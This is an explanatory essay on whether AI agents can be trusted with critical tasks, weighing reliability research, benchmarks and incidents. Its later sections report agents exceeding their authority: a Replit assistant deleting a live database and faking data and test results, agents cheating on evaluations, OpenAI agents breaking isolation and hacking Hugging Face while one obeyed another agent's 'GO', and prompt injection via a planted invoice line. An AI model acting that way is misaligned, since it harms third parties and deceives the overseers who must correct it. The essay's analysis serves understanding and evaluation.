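# Can AI agents be trusted with critical tasks? The arguments and the evidence

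## What the question asks

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools, without a person directing each step. For example, a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides what the shop owes and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the shop's refund policy is not. Companies already use agents to change code, manage databases and run multi-step office workflows. Conference panels, boards and legislators keep asking whether agents can take on critical tasks as well. A task is critical if failure can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse or to stop in time.

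Some people answer that agents are not yet dependable enough. Others reply that the people and organisations now doing the work also fail, sometimes badly, and that a fair test compares agents with them rather than with perfection. The two sides often answer different questions, because "can we trust agents with critical tasks?" doesn't specify the task, how much power the agent has to act, or what would count as trust.

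### The question on stage

In the programme for the December 2025 AI Summit in New York, the organisers asked whether AI should be a "trusted advisor" or take autonomous action in fields such as healthcare, finance and public safety (Informa Connect, *Panel Debate*, 2025). Much the same question came up that month at Brainstorm AI, Fortune magazine's conference in San Francisco, and *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reports the answers.

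Dev Rishi, who runs the AI business of the security company Rubrik, met executives from 180 companies over four months in 2025. About half of the companies were still experimenting and building prototypes, 25% were moving prototypes into real use, 13% were spreading agents across the whole company, and 12% had not started. None had reached full autonomy, the last of Rishi's phases. He said that companies were struggling to get from agents that look things up to agents that act, and named security and governance as the main obstacle. His adoption figures, which come from one vendor's meetings, show that companies were holding back. This is some evidence of what executives feared but very little evidence of how the agents would have performed.

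Rakesh Jain, who heads cloud and AI engineering at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, wanted doctors to validate everything before anyone acts on it. He also expected that an agent trained on the expertise of several doctors could catch tumours in dense tissue that a single radiologist might miss. Even then, he said, "you still have to have a human judgment in there." So he would not let an agent act alone even on a task where it was more accurate than a doctor.

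Chandhu Nair, who leads data and AI at the home-improvement retailer Lowe's, came closest to the opposing view. "Systems can make mistakes, just like humans can as well," he said, adding that being able to explain a mistake and recover from it matters equally. His remark partly supports both sides, because he accepts error as normal but sets a condition that many agents may not meet. He also conceded that it is hard to trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.

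Kathleen Peters, chief innovation officer at the credit-reporting company Experian, predicted breaches and agents that "go rogue in unexpected ways". Her prediction came true in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. At a Harvard panel that September, the speakers moved the discussion from whether agents are good enough to how anyone would know. Avijit Ghosh, a panelist who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, declined to discuss the attack. According to Harvard Gazette's *Who’s in charge here?*, he complained instead of "benchmark maxing", or publishing more and more test scores to win public confidence. Jeff Dunn, chief operating officer of the Digital Trust Council, called any evaluation that nobody has validated or audited "just a marketing stunt". Ghosh wanted evaluators to measure both what a system does and how it affects people.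 He also wanted the public to be able to file reports, because a short list of approved evaluators would miss faults that outsiders find by chance.

Rishi and Peters work for companies that sell protection against agents. Rubrik launched its Agent Cloud about seven weeks before Gerut's article appeared, and Rubrik's *Unleash Agents. Not Risk* (2025) describes software that monitors a company's agents, enforces rules on them and undoes their unwanted actions. Experian also sells agents, and in 2025 it was promoting an "agentic AI-powered" assistant for financial institutions. It has since launched Agent Trust, a service that ties a shopping agent to a verified customer, and Experian (2026) quotes Peters as saying that such commerce "will not scale without trust". Both companies gain if customers believe that agents are dangerous and that a product can contain the danger. That doesn't make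 either speaker wrong, but the claim that security is the main thing holding companies back needs support from someone who doesn't sell security. Jain and Nair spoke for organisations that buy or build agents for their own use.

### Which tasks are critical

Which tasks are critical depends on the setting, since a hospital and a hardware shop have different things to lose. To judge how critical a task is, it helps to ask how bad a failure could be, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much time people have to intervene.

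| Task | Severity of a failure | Reversibility | Time left to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund to one customer | A small loss of money | Usually good: the shop can correct the account | Days |
| A change to a live database, the one a business is running on | Lost records, or a service that stops | Good with a recent backup that works, otherwise poor | Seconds before the change takes hold; after that, damage grows until someone notices |
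| A drug dose | Injury or death | Often poor once the patient has received it | The interval between the order and the dose; after that, perhaps minutes |

On these grades, the drug dose is a critical task, the database change is critical unless a working backup exists, and the single refund is not critical. But an agent that sends ten thousand wrong refunds overnight does serious harm, even though each refund is trivial. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service work and found that they broke the rules most often by making wrong charges and refunds.

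The grade also depends on the agent's authority, meaning the actions that the people in charge allow it to take. A shop can cap refunds at £50, an engineer can let the agent work on a copy of the database, and a hospital can let it propose a dose but require a doctor to sign before it is given. Each of these limits makes the task less dangerous without changing the AI model. But an agent's reach, meaning what its tools let it do, can exceed its authority. Rabanser and colleagues cite the software company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a live database because its tools let it, although its instructions forbade it.

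Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School placed AI systems on a scale from plain tools, such as autocorrect, to full agents with a name and a personality. The scale suits his interest in how dealing with machines affects people's well-being. For critical tasks, a system's personality matters much less than what it can do. A nameless script that can delete a database is a bigger worry than a friendly assistant that can only read out opening hours.

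### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Philosophers use "trust" more narrowly than conference speakers do. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about. People must hand some of it over to others, and without trust those things would be unsafe. This fits agents well, since a company that gives an agent its customer records has put something it values in the agent's care. But Baier also separates trust from mere reliance. On her account, trusting someone means relying on their good will, so trust can fail in a way that mere reliance cannot.

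She wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later paper that quotes the line, says that most philosophers have since forgotten the category of being let down and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. For example, someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it fails to ring. A friend who promised to wake them and forgot has let them down, though hardly betrayed them.

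In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) adds that trust, in the rich sense of the word, also requires showing the other party that you are relying on them and expecting this to give them more reason to prove reliable. A new employee may well work harder because the manager is visibly counting on them. In Gerut's account of the Brainstorm AI panel, nobody suggested that an agent would take more care over a database because the company had shown that it was relying on the agent.

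The panelists usually use "trust" to mean reliance. Peters asked what a company can fall back on if an agent invents an answer or the power fails. *Citi, Ford, and Experian share their strategies for scaling AI agents* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a June 2026 panel where one speaker took "can you trust it?" to mean whether the agent is right and whether anyone can stop it when it is wrong. A person could ask the same questions about a lift. The word "rogue" and Jain's comparison of a corrupted agent to an autoimmune disease are exceptions, because they suggest disloyalty. Even in these cases, the practical worry is still about reliance, since the agent may act outside its authority and from the inside, where defences are weakest.

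Trust and reliance are things that people do or feel, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever they rely on. A company may rely on an agent that doesn't deserve it, or refuse to rely on one that does. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made this point in October 2026 at a San Francisco debate, Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?* (2026). Did people start trusting agents, she asks in Open to Debate's *Transcript*, "or are we just kinda using them because we need to?" She asks people to inspect Signal's code to see whether it is trustworthy, instead of simply trusting Signal. If Whittaker is right, wide use of agents is poor evidence that they are trustworthy, and a survey showing that people feel confident would not be much better.

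For critical tasks, the useful question is whether an agent is dependable enough to reasonably rely on for a given task and with a given level of authority. This is trustworthiness in a modest sense that doesn't require good will.

### The two arguments

The case against runs as follows.

- **A1.** Critical work needs failures that are rare, bounded and foreseeable.
- **A2.** Nobody has shown that agents fail in that way.
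- **A3.** The checks now available do not close the gap.
- **Conclusion:** agents should not yet have authority over critical tasks.

The case for agents starts from the existing process: the people, checks, rules and older software that do the work today, taken together.

- **B1.** Existing processes fail often.
- **B2.** The existing process is the right yardstick for an agent.
- **B3.** On some tasks agents fail no more often than the existing process, and no worse.
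- **Conclusion:** for some tasks, it is reasonable to rely on agents now.

A1 comes from industries where failures can kill people. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where regulators and standards bodies expect a system to behave consistently, to limit the damage when it fails and to get worse gradually under stress. The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In practice, the "foreseeable" part of A1 may matter more than the "rare" part. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 of them wrong, a success rate of 90%. If all 100 are claims from abroad, staff can take over the foreign claims and leave the agent the rest. If nothing distinguishes the 100 from the other claims, someone has to check all 1,000 or the insurer has to accept the errors.

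A2 is a claim about missing proof, so its defenders need not believe that agents are bad at the work. They do need to say what proof would satisfy them, because without a standard no evidence could change their answer from "not yet" to "yes". Rabanser and colleagues provide some of the evidence for A2. Across the 15 models they tested, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while ability improved rapidly. A3 has to rule out the obvious reply, which is to back up the agent with a doctor, a monitoring system or an undo button. Jain's hospital and Rubrik's product both depend on A3 being false, at least for some tasks.

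On the other side, B1 concerns the errors that get out of the whole process. A colleague may catch many of a clerk's slips before any customer sees them, so comparing the agent with the clerk alone would make the agent look better than it should. The argument depends most on B2, which people often assume without defending. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Whittaker's opponent in San Francisco, did defend it. "Look at the status quo", he told the audience, where companies already have many ways to see into people's private lives. He added that only the wealthy could delegate such chores before. For everyone else, the agent may be doing a task that nobody did before, so the standard it has to meet is low. Those who reject B2 answer that error rates leave out things that matter, such as who is legally responsible for a mistake. B3 is the most testable of the six premises, and whether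 it is true depends on the task.

The two conclusions are compatible, because "not yet" describes critical tasks as a class and "for some tasks" requires only that agents can be trusted with a few of them. A shop could sensibly let an agent send small refunds this year while a hospital refuses to let one set doses. The answer can also change for the same agent on the same task, depending on how much authority it has. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) gives a similar answer in a headline, "It depends"; Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the financial-software company Taktile, wants rules, testing and human review for the cases that call for judgment.

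Two answers conflict only if they concern the same task, the same authority and the same date. Suppose a hospital's current dosing method seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and an agent in a trial harms one in 2,000, but nobody can say which patients are at risk from the agent or how bad its worst error would be. Someone who accepts B2 and considers the trial enough for B3 would switch to the agent because it halves the rate of harm. Someone who holds to A1 would wait. They agree on both rates, so more precise estimates would not resolve their disagreement. Evidence about the agent's worst errors might, and so might examining whether the hospital's own failures are rare, bounded and foreseeable.

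## Whether agents do the same task right every time

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give an agent one try at each task and report the share it got right. Rabanser and colleagues object that this number doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or how well it would handle a reworded request. These gaps matter for premises A1 and A2. A1 requires failures to be rare, bounded and foreseeable, and an average success rate is evidence only of how rare they are.

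### One task, many attempts

Researchers measure repeatability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success each time, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If eight airline customers made the same refund request, this agent would probably handle at least one request incorrectly.

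Pass@k, a measure with a confusingly similar name, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is above 99.99%. Pass@k is useful when failed attempts can be thrown away, as when a programmer generates eight versions of some code and keeps one that works, but it doesn't help with tasks like sending money, where a wrong payment can't simply be discarded.

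The 43% is a worst case, though. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 10. Its average and its pass^8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. So an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere between 43% and 90%, and you can't tell where from the average alone. An agent at the top of that range fails at the same tasks every time, which makes its failures as easy to plan around as the foreign claims in the insurance example, while an agent at the bottom has a 10% chance of failing at any task on each attempt.

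AI agents fail some tasks every time and others only some of the time. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party, and ran each errand three times under identical settings. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 12, passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least once in 75.1% of the sets of three and all three times in 48.8%. With a flat 62.5% chance on every errand, it would have passed all three only 24% of the time, so many of its failures were concentrated on particular errands. These figures imply that it failed all three attempts in about 25% of the sets and gave mixed results in about 26%. In the mixed sets, anyone who relied on the agent after seeing it succeed once would have been making a mistake.

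TechCrunch's article of 24 November 2026, "Even the best AI agents struggle with everyday life", is based on a benchmark called ShellBench. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* correctly states the main finding in its title. An attempt failed if the agent missed any item on a checklist, so one omission counted as much as a wrong answer. In the dinner errand, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent hadn't named the files that supported its choice. An auditor would object to the same omission in a set of accounts, though friends going out to dinner wouldn't mind it.

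The grading was also inconsistent. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models tested, graded 90 of the 100 errands. People who checked a sample of its verdicts on single checklist items agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 finished submissions several times, six received both a pass and a fail. So part of the inconsistency in the results comes from the grader. Wrongful fails probably distort the all-three figure most, because a single one makes the whole set count as failed.

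The checklists also included safety requirements, and 15.7% of all attempts broke at least one. Among attempts that got everything else right, 9.9% did. In a task about freight bills, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which is clearly a failure. But of the publicly released safety requirements, agents most often missed the one to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup also failed it, so the safety figures partly measure whether an answer was complete. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to measure harm, so their results are evidence of how often agents fail but provide hardly any evidence of how serious those failures are.

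### One task, many steps

Critical work often takes many steps, and small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the job, it finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time. Sceptics often cite this calculation, which assumes that no error is noticed and fixed. People do catch and fix their errors, and agents could too. If the agent or the software around it fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 is left with an uncorrected error, and the same job succeeds about 90% of the time.

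The table shows how much depends on recovery for an agent that slips on 1% of its steps.

| Slips caught and repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 90% |

Whether agents catch nine mistakes in ten depends on the kind of mistake. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made the agents' tools fail with a 20% probability, and most models did nearly as well as before. But a tool that times out usually produces an error message, whereas a refund of the wrong amount doesn't, so the agent has to notice the mistake itself.

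The evidence is less favourable on unannounced mistakes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) covers computer tasks that take hundreds of steps. Agents often failed even though many of their individual steps were sound, because they couldn't keep making progress, check whether the work was finished, or complete it within budget. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a start-up for a simulated year, with a growing payroll and some hostile clients, so early mistakes made later months harder. Only three models consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million, which shows that an agent can do well on a long task. Both studies are from the first seven months of 2026, and newer models may recover better.

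A company might try to catch more errors by having a second agent check the first. If the worker errs once in 100 steps, the checker misses one error in ten, and their failures are unrelated, about one uncaught error remains per 1,000 steps. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn that multiplying the rates is then invalid. For example, if an agent misreads a refund policy, a second copy of it may misread the policy the same way and approve the mistake.

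### The Princeton study

The most detailed evidence for A2 is a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They corrected it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning after readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation of outcome consistency. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint may therefore be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 466 general tasks that require browsing the web, handling files or reasoning in several steps, and they used 165 of them. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service worker, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used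 only the other 26. They took four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task under the same conditions | Low across all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Five rewordings of each instruction, faulty tools, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many stumbled over rewordings |
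| Predictability | After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 | Newer models judge their average success better, but on GAIA they are no better at telling which tasks they got wrong |
| Safety | An AI judge looked for broken rules and graded how serious each breach was | Newer models break fewer rules, and serious breaches are rare |

To score the consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the share of runs that succeed at a task, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1. One that succeeds in four out of five runs (p = 0.8) scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, because its next result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks.

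An agent that fails every time has p = 0 and also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately, to measure consistency separately from ability, and because a company can plan around a task that its agent never manages. A high score is therefore reassuring only if the success rate is also high. They found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. Weaker models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 by chance rather than 0, so the published scores probably make erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

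The agents varied in how they worked as well as in whether they succeeded. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used for the same task varied widely. Rewording an instruction hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid moves, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can search for something else entirely.

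The results on predictability matter most for the word "foreseeable" in A1. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has clearly improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, although all the agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. An agent has good discrimination if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it got right than on the ones it got wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence scores don't help its owner find the 30% that failed.

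Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved somewhat on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying their mistakes, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company that wants its staff to review only the doubtful cases can't yet rely on the agent to identify them. However, the researchers tested only the cheapest method, which is to ask the agent how confident it is. They mention other methods, such as having a separate model read the record of each run or training a predictor on past failures, but reject them as impractical for ordinary users. A bank or a hospital might well find them worth the expense.

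The researchers list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of what agents do, the researchers chose the metrics partly by judgment, and an AI model judged safety. They also reduced the randomness of the models' output wherever they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those in the study.

For each benchmark, they also used only one scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. *ShellBench* compared five scaffolds and found that the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates and the choice of scaffold for 0.36%. Among the five best models, the scaffold's share rose to 16.5%. A different scaffold would therefore probably not have changed the broad ranking by success rate, though it might have changed how repeatable the results were.

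The makeup of the overall reliability score is another reason for caution about the study's best-known finding, that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Consistency of outcomes makes up only one ninth of the score. Consistency in the order and type of actions makes up another ninth, as does steady use of computing, and many users care about neither. Two more ninths come from coping with faulty tools and changed formats, where most models already scored too near the top to improve much. The slow rise in the overall score is therefore weaker evidence for A2 than the separate results on consistency and discrimination.

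### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they call this point "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They add that two models with the same success rate can differ greatly in consistency, since one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails on different tasks each time.

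The last part of this reply is right, as the two agents with a 90% average showed, but the part about harder benchmarks is less convincing. A shop's refund requests don't get harder because researchers have written a harder test. If an agent's success rate on those requests rises to 99.9%, its pass^8 must be at least 99.2%, however its failures are spread. A capable enough agent will therefore be consistent on a fixed, narrow job, so the objection holds for "rare" but not for "bounded" or "foreseeable". The one refund in 1,000 that goes wrong might be a pound too high or a million pounds too high, because the success rate doesn't measure the size of an error.

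The other objection is that people don't always want reliability. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm would be disappointed to get the same ten ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight the dimensions to suit their purpose or leave some out. That option is sensible for a brainstorming tool but hardly matters for critical tasks, where nobody wants outcomes to vary. It also lets a seller choose the weights that make its product look good. The researchers warn that people can game their metrics, so a buyer should ask for the separate scores.

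These objections reflect a disagreement about what "reliable" should mean. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and an agent may receive almost any request. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, want to keep the definition. They say anyone who claims a system is reliable should define failure, describe the conditions the system will work in, and provide evidence gathered under those conditions.

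Rabanser and colleagues are probably right about general assistants. For an agent that only handles refunds under £50 at one shop, the engineers' definition looks workable, because the shop can list the requests it receives and decide what counts as a wrong refund. Pan and colleagues add two conditions that a shop could easily overlook. The first is that an agent should count as having succeeded if it notices that it lacks information and hands the case to a person. The second is that the evidence is no longer valid once anything important changes, including the model, the instructions or the tools. OpenAI alone replaced its best model more than once in the second half of 2026, so a buyer who always wants the latest one would have to keep repeating the tests.

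### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. People usually quote the horizon for a 50% success rate, which is an odd standard for judging dependability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures at both 50% and 80% for two OpenAI models from that year.

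| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

These models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time, and 80% is still far too low for critical work. If GPT-5's success rate fell with task length along the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly fit to such data, its horizon at 99% would have been about half a minute. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated far from two data points, but it shows why a model that can do two hours of skilled work half the time may not be ready to do five minutes of it unsupervised.

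Both models are now old, and later ones have much longer horizons. But the measurements have become harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. This finding is more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

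Naam's more basic criticism, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work because they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than forecasts derived from METR's chart. He says the gap at 80% success widened between June and October 2026.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports some of OpenAI's figures. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains for about half a year, but the agents still failed most of the tasks in both groups. They completed 79% of tasks that involved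 monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

Naam's criticism is a strong objection to treating a time horizon as a guarantee of how an agent will perform on real work. But like other averages, time horizons and OpenAI's internal figures don't measure whether an agent gets the same task right every time. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it completes each task half the time.

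### Professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that people pay for. More than 250 experts contributed to its 1,490 tasks, which span 55 fields and draw on projects the experts had already completed, many of them over days or weeks. The researchers give the example of a suitable task as cutting a running cheetah out of one video and placing it convincingly in another. Software compares the agent's work with the expert's result, so no human judge is needed. The researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them. When the paper came out in June, 323 tasks were still awaiting a quality check.

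In this paper, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average across the mainstream combinations of model and software. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex software with GPT-5.5, passed more of them, but still under 10%. It also stayed below 50% on the easiest tier, despite scoring 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work. A company relying on the Terminal-Bench score would have badly overestimated what the agent could do in an architect's office.

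The June results no longer show how well the best agents perform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the exam, among other results, to support its claim that the model leads in using computers. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the launch charts for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models also include the exam, and that the top scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are similar in most of those charts.

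Higher scores on the exam won't necessarily mean more consistent agents. An agent that fails a task every time scores a perfect 1 on the Princeton measure of consistency. If the next model completes that task half the time, it is more capable, but its consistency on the task has dropped to 0. This may partly explain why consistency has barely improved while ability has risen so fast, because each new model can do some tasks that its predecessor never managed, but only some of the time. A company is most likely to hand an agent a new task at that stage, soon after first seeing it succeed.

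## Agents that act outside their authority

An agent can break rules while doing what its owner asked. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant carried out what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous hack. If the hack got him a place, a benchmark that checked only for the booking would count it as a success.

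This is why a high success rate doesn't guarantee a low risk. Suppose an agent gets 999 of 1,000 bookings right. It may have exceeded its authority in any number of those 999 without lowering its success rate. Some of the ShellBench attempts that got everything else right broke a safety requirement in this way. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can take an unexpected step that leaves a bank vulnerable, and that the problem may be hard to spot while it grows.

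Success and overreach can even increase together, because an agent that never gives up will finish more tasks but will also try more of the routes its owner has ruled out when it gets stuck. Such failures are relevant to the word "bounded" in premise A1. A wrong refund costs at most what the agent can send, but an agent that leaves its assigned systems can harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

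### Three sources of overreach

Sometimes an agent misreads an instruction. An owner who says "clear out the old records" may mean last year's duplicates, and the agent may delete accounts that the law requires the firm to keep. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Ally Bank emailed its customers in November 2026 to warn them about misunderstood instructions and unintended actions. A safety researcher at Meta told an agent built with the OpenClaw software to manage her inbox, and it deleted the whole inbox. This may be an example of a misreading, but The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) gives the case only one sentence and says that the inbox was bigger than the agent could handle, so the cause may have been something else.

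In other cases, the agent's instructions contain a limit, and the agent crosses it to reach its goal. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The fitness class looks like an example, since "book me a place" doesn't give permission to break into anything.

An outsider can also mislead the agent through what it reads. An AI model receives its owner's orders as text, just as it receives emails, web pages and files, so it can mistake something in those for an order. Engineers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. The agent may obey the fraudster even if the owner's instructions were clear and it has no tendency to do more than it was asked.

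The case of Replit's assistant, which deleted a database at the start-up SaaStr in July 2025, is harder to classify. The start-up was in a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the assistant wiped the live database and then generated fake data, including 4,000 users who didn't exist, along with fabricated reports and false test results. The Journal says it did this to cover its tracks, but a model that simply fills gaps with invented material could leave the same traces. It is also unclear whether the assistant misread the freeze or overrode it. The answer affects the choice of remedy, because clearer wording helps only with a misreading.

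### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face.

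According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before anyone knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

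The agents probably didn't misread their instructions. Wijk and his co-investigators say that the instructions clearly allowed only one way of solving each task, and that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. In its reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, but a company has to clean up its servers after an intrusion even if the intruder meant no harm.

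The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

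This helps the case for agents in one respect, because failures that cluster on impossible tasks are partly foreseeable. An employer could give the agent a safe way to stop and reward it for saying that it is stuck. But real tasks aren't labelled as impossible, and an agent may try for hours before discovering that a customer's request can't be met.

The average rate across all agents is a poor guide to how those on the board behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in. Someone who had watched a few hundred agents that never found the board would have badly underestimated what the same models would do once they found it.

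Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation and ran the code. The sender had no authority to approve this, so the exchange resembles prompt injection, except that the misleading message came from another of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI concluded that its agents are "not thoroughly discerning" about whom they work with, and it is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

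OpenAI also blamed its decision to run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, and training that had rewarded some kinds of cheating. An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of these findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

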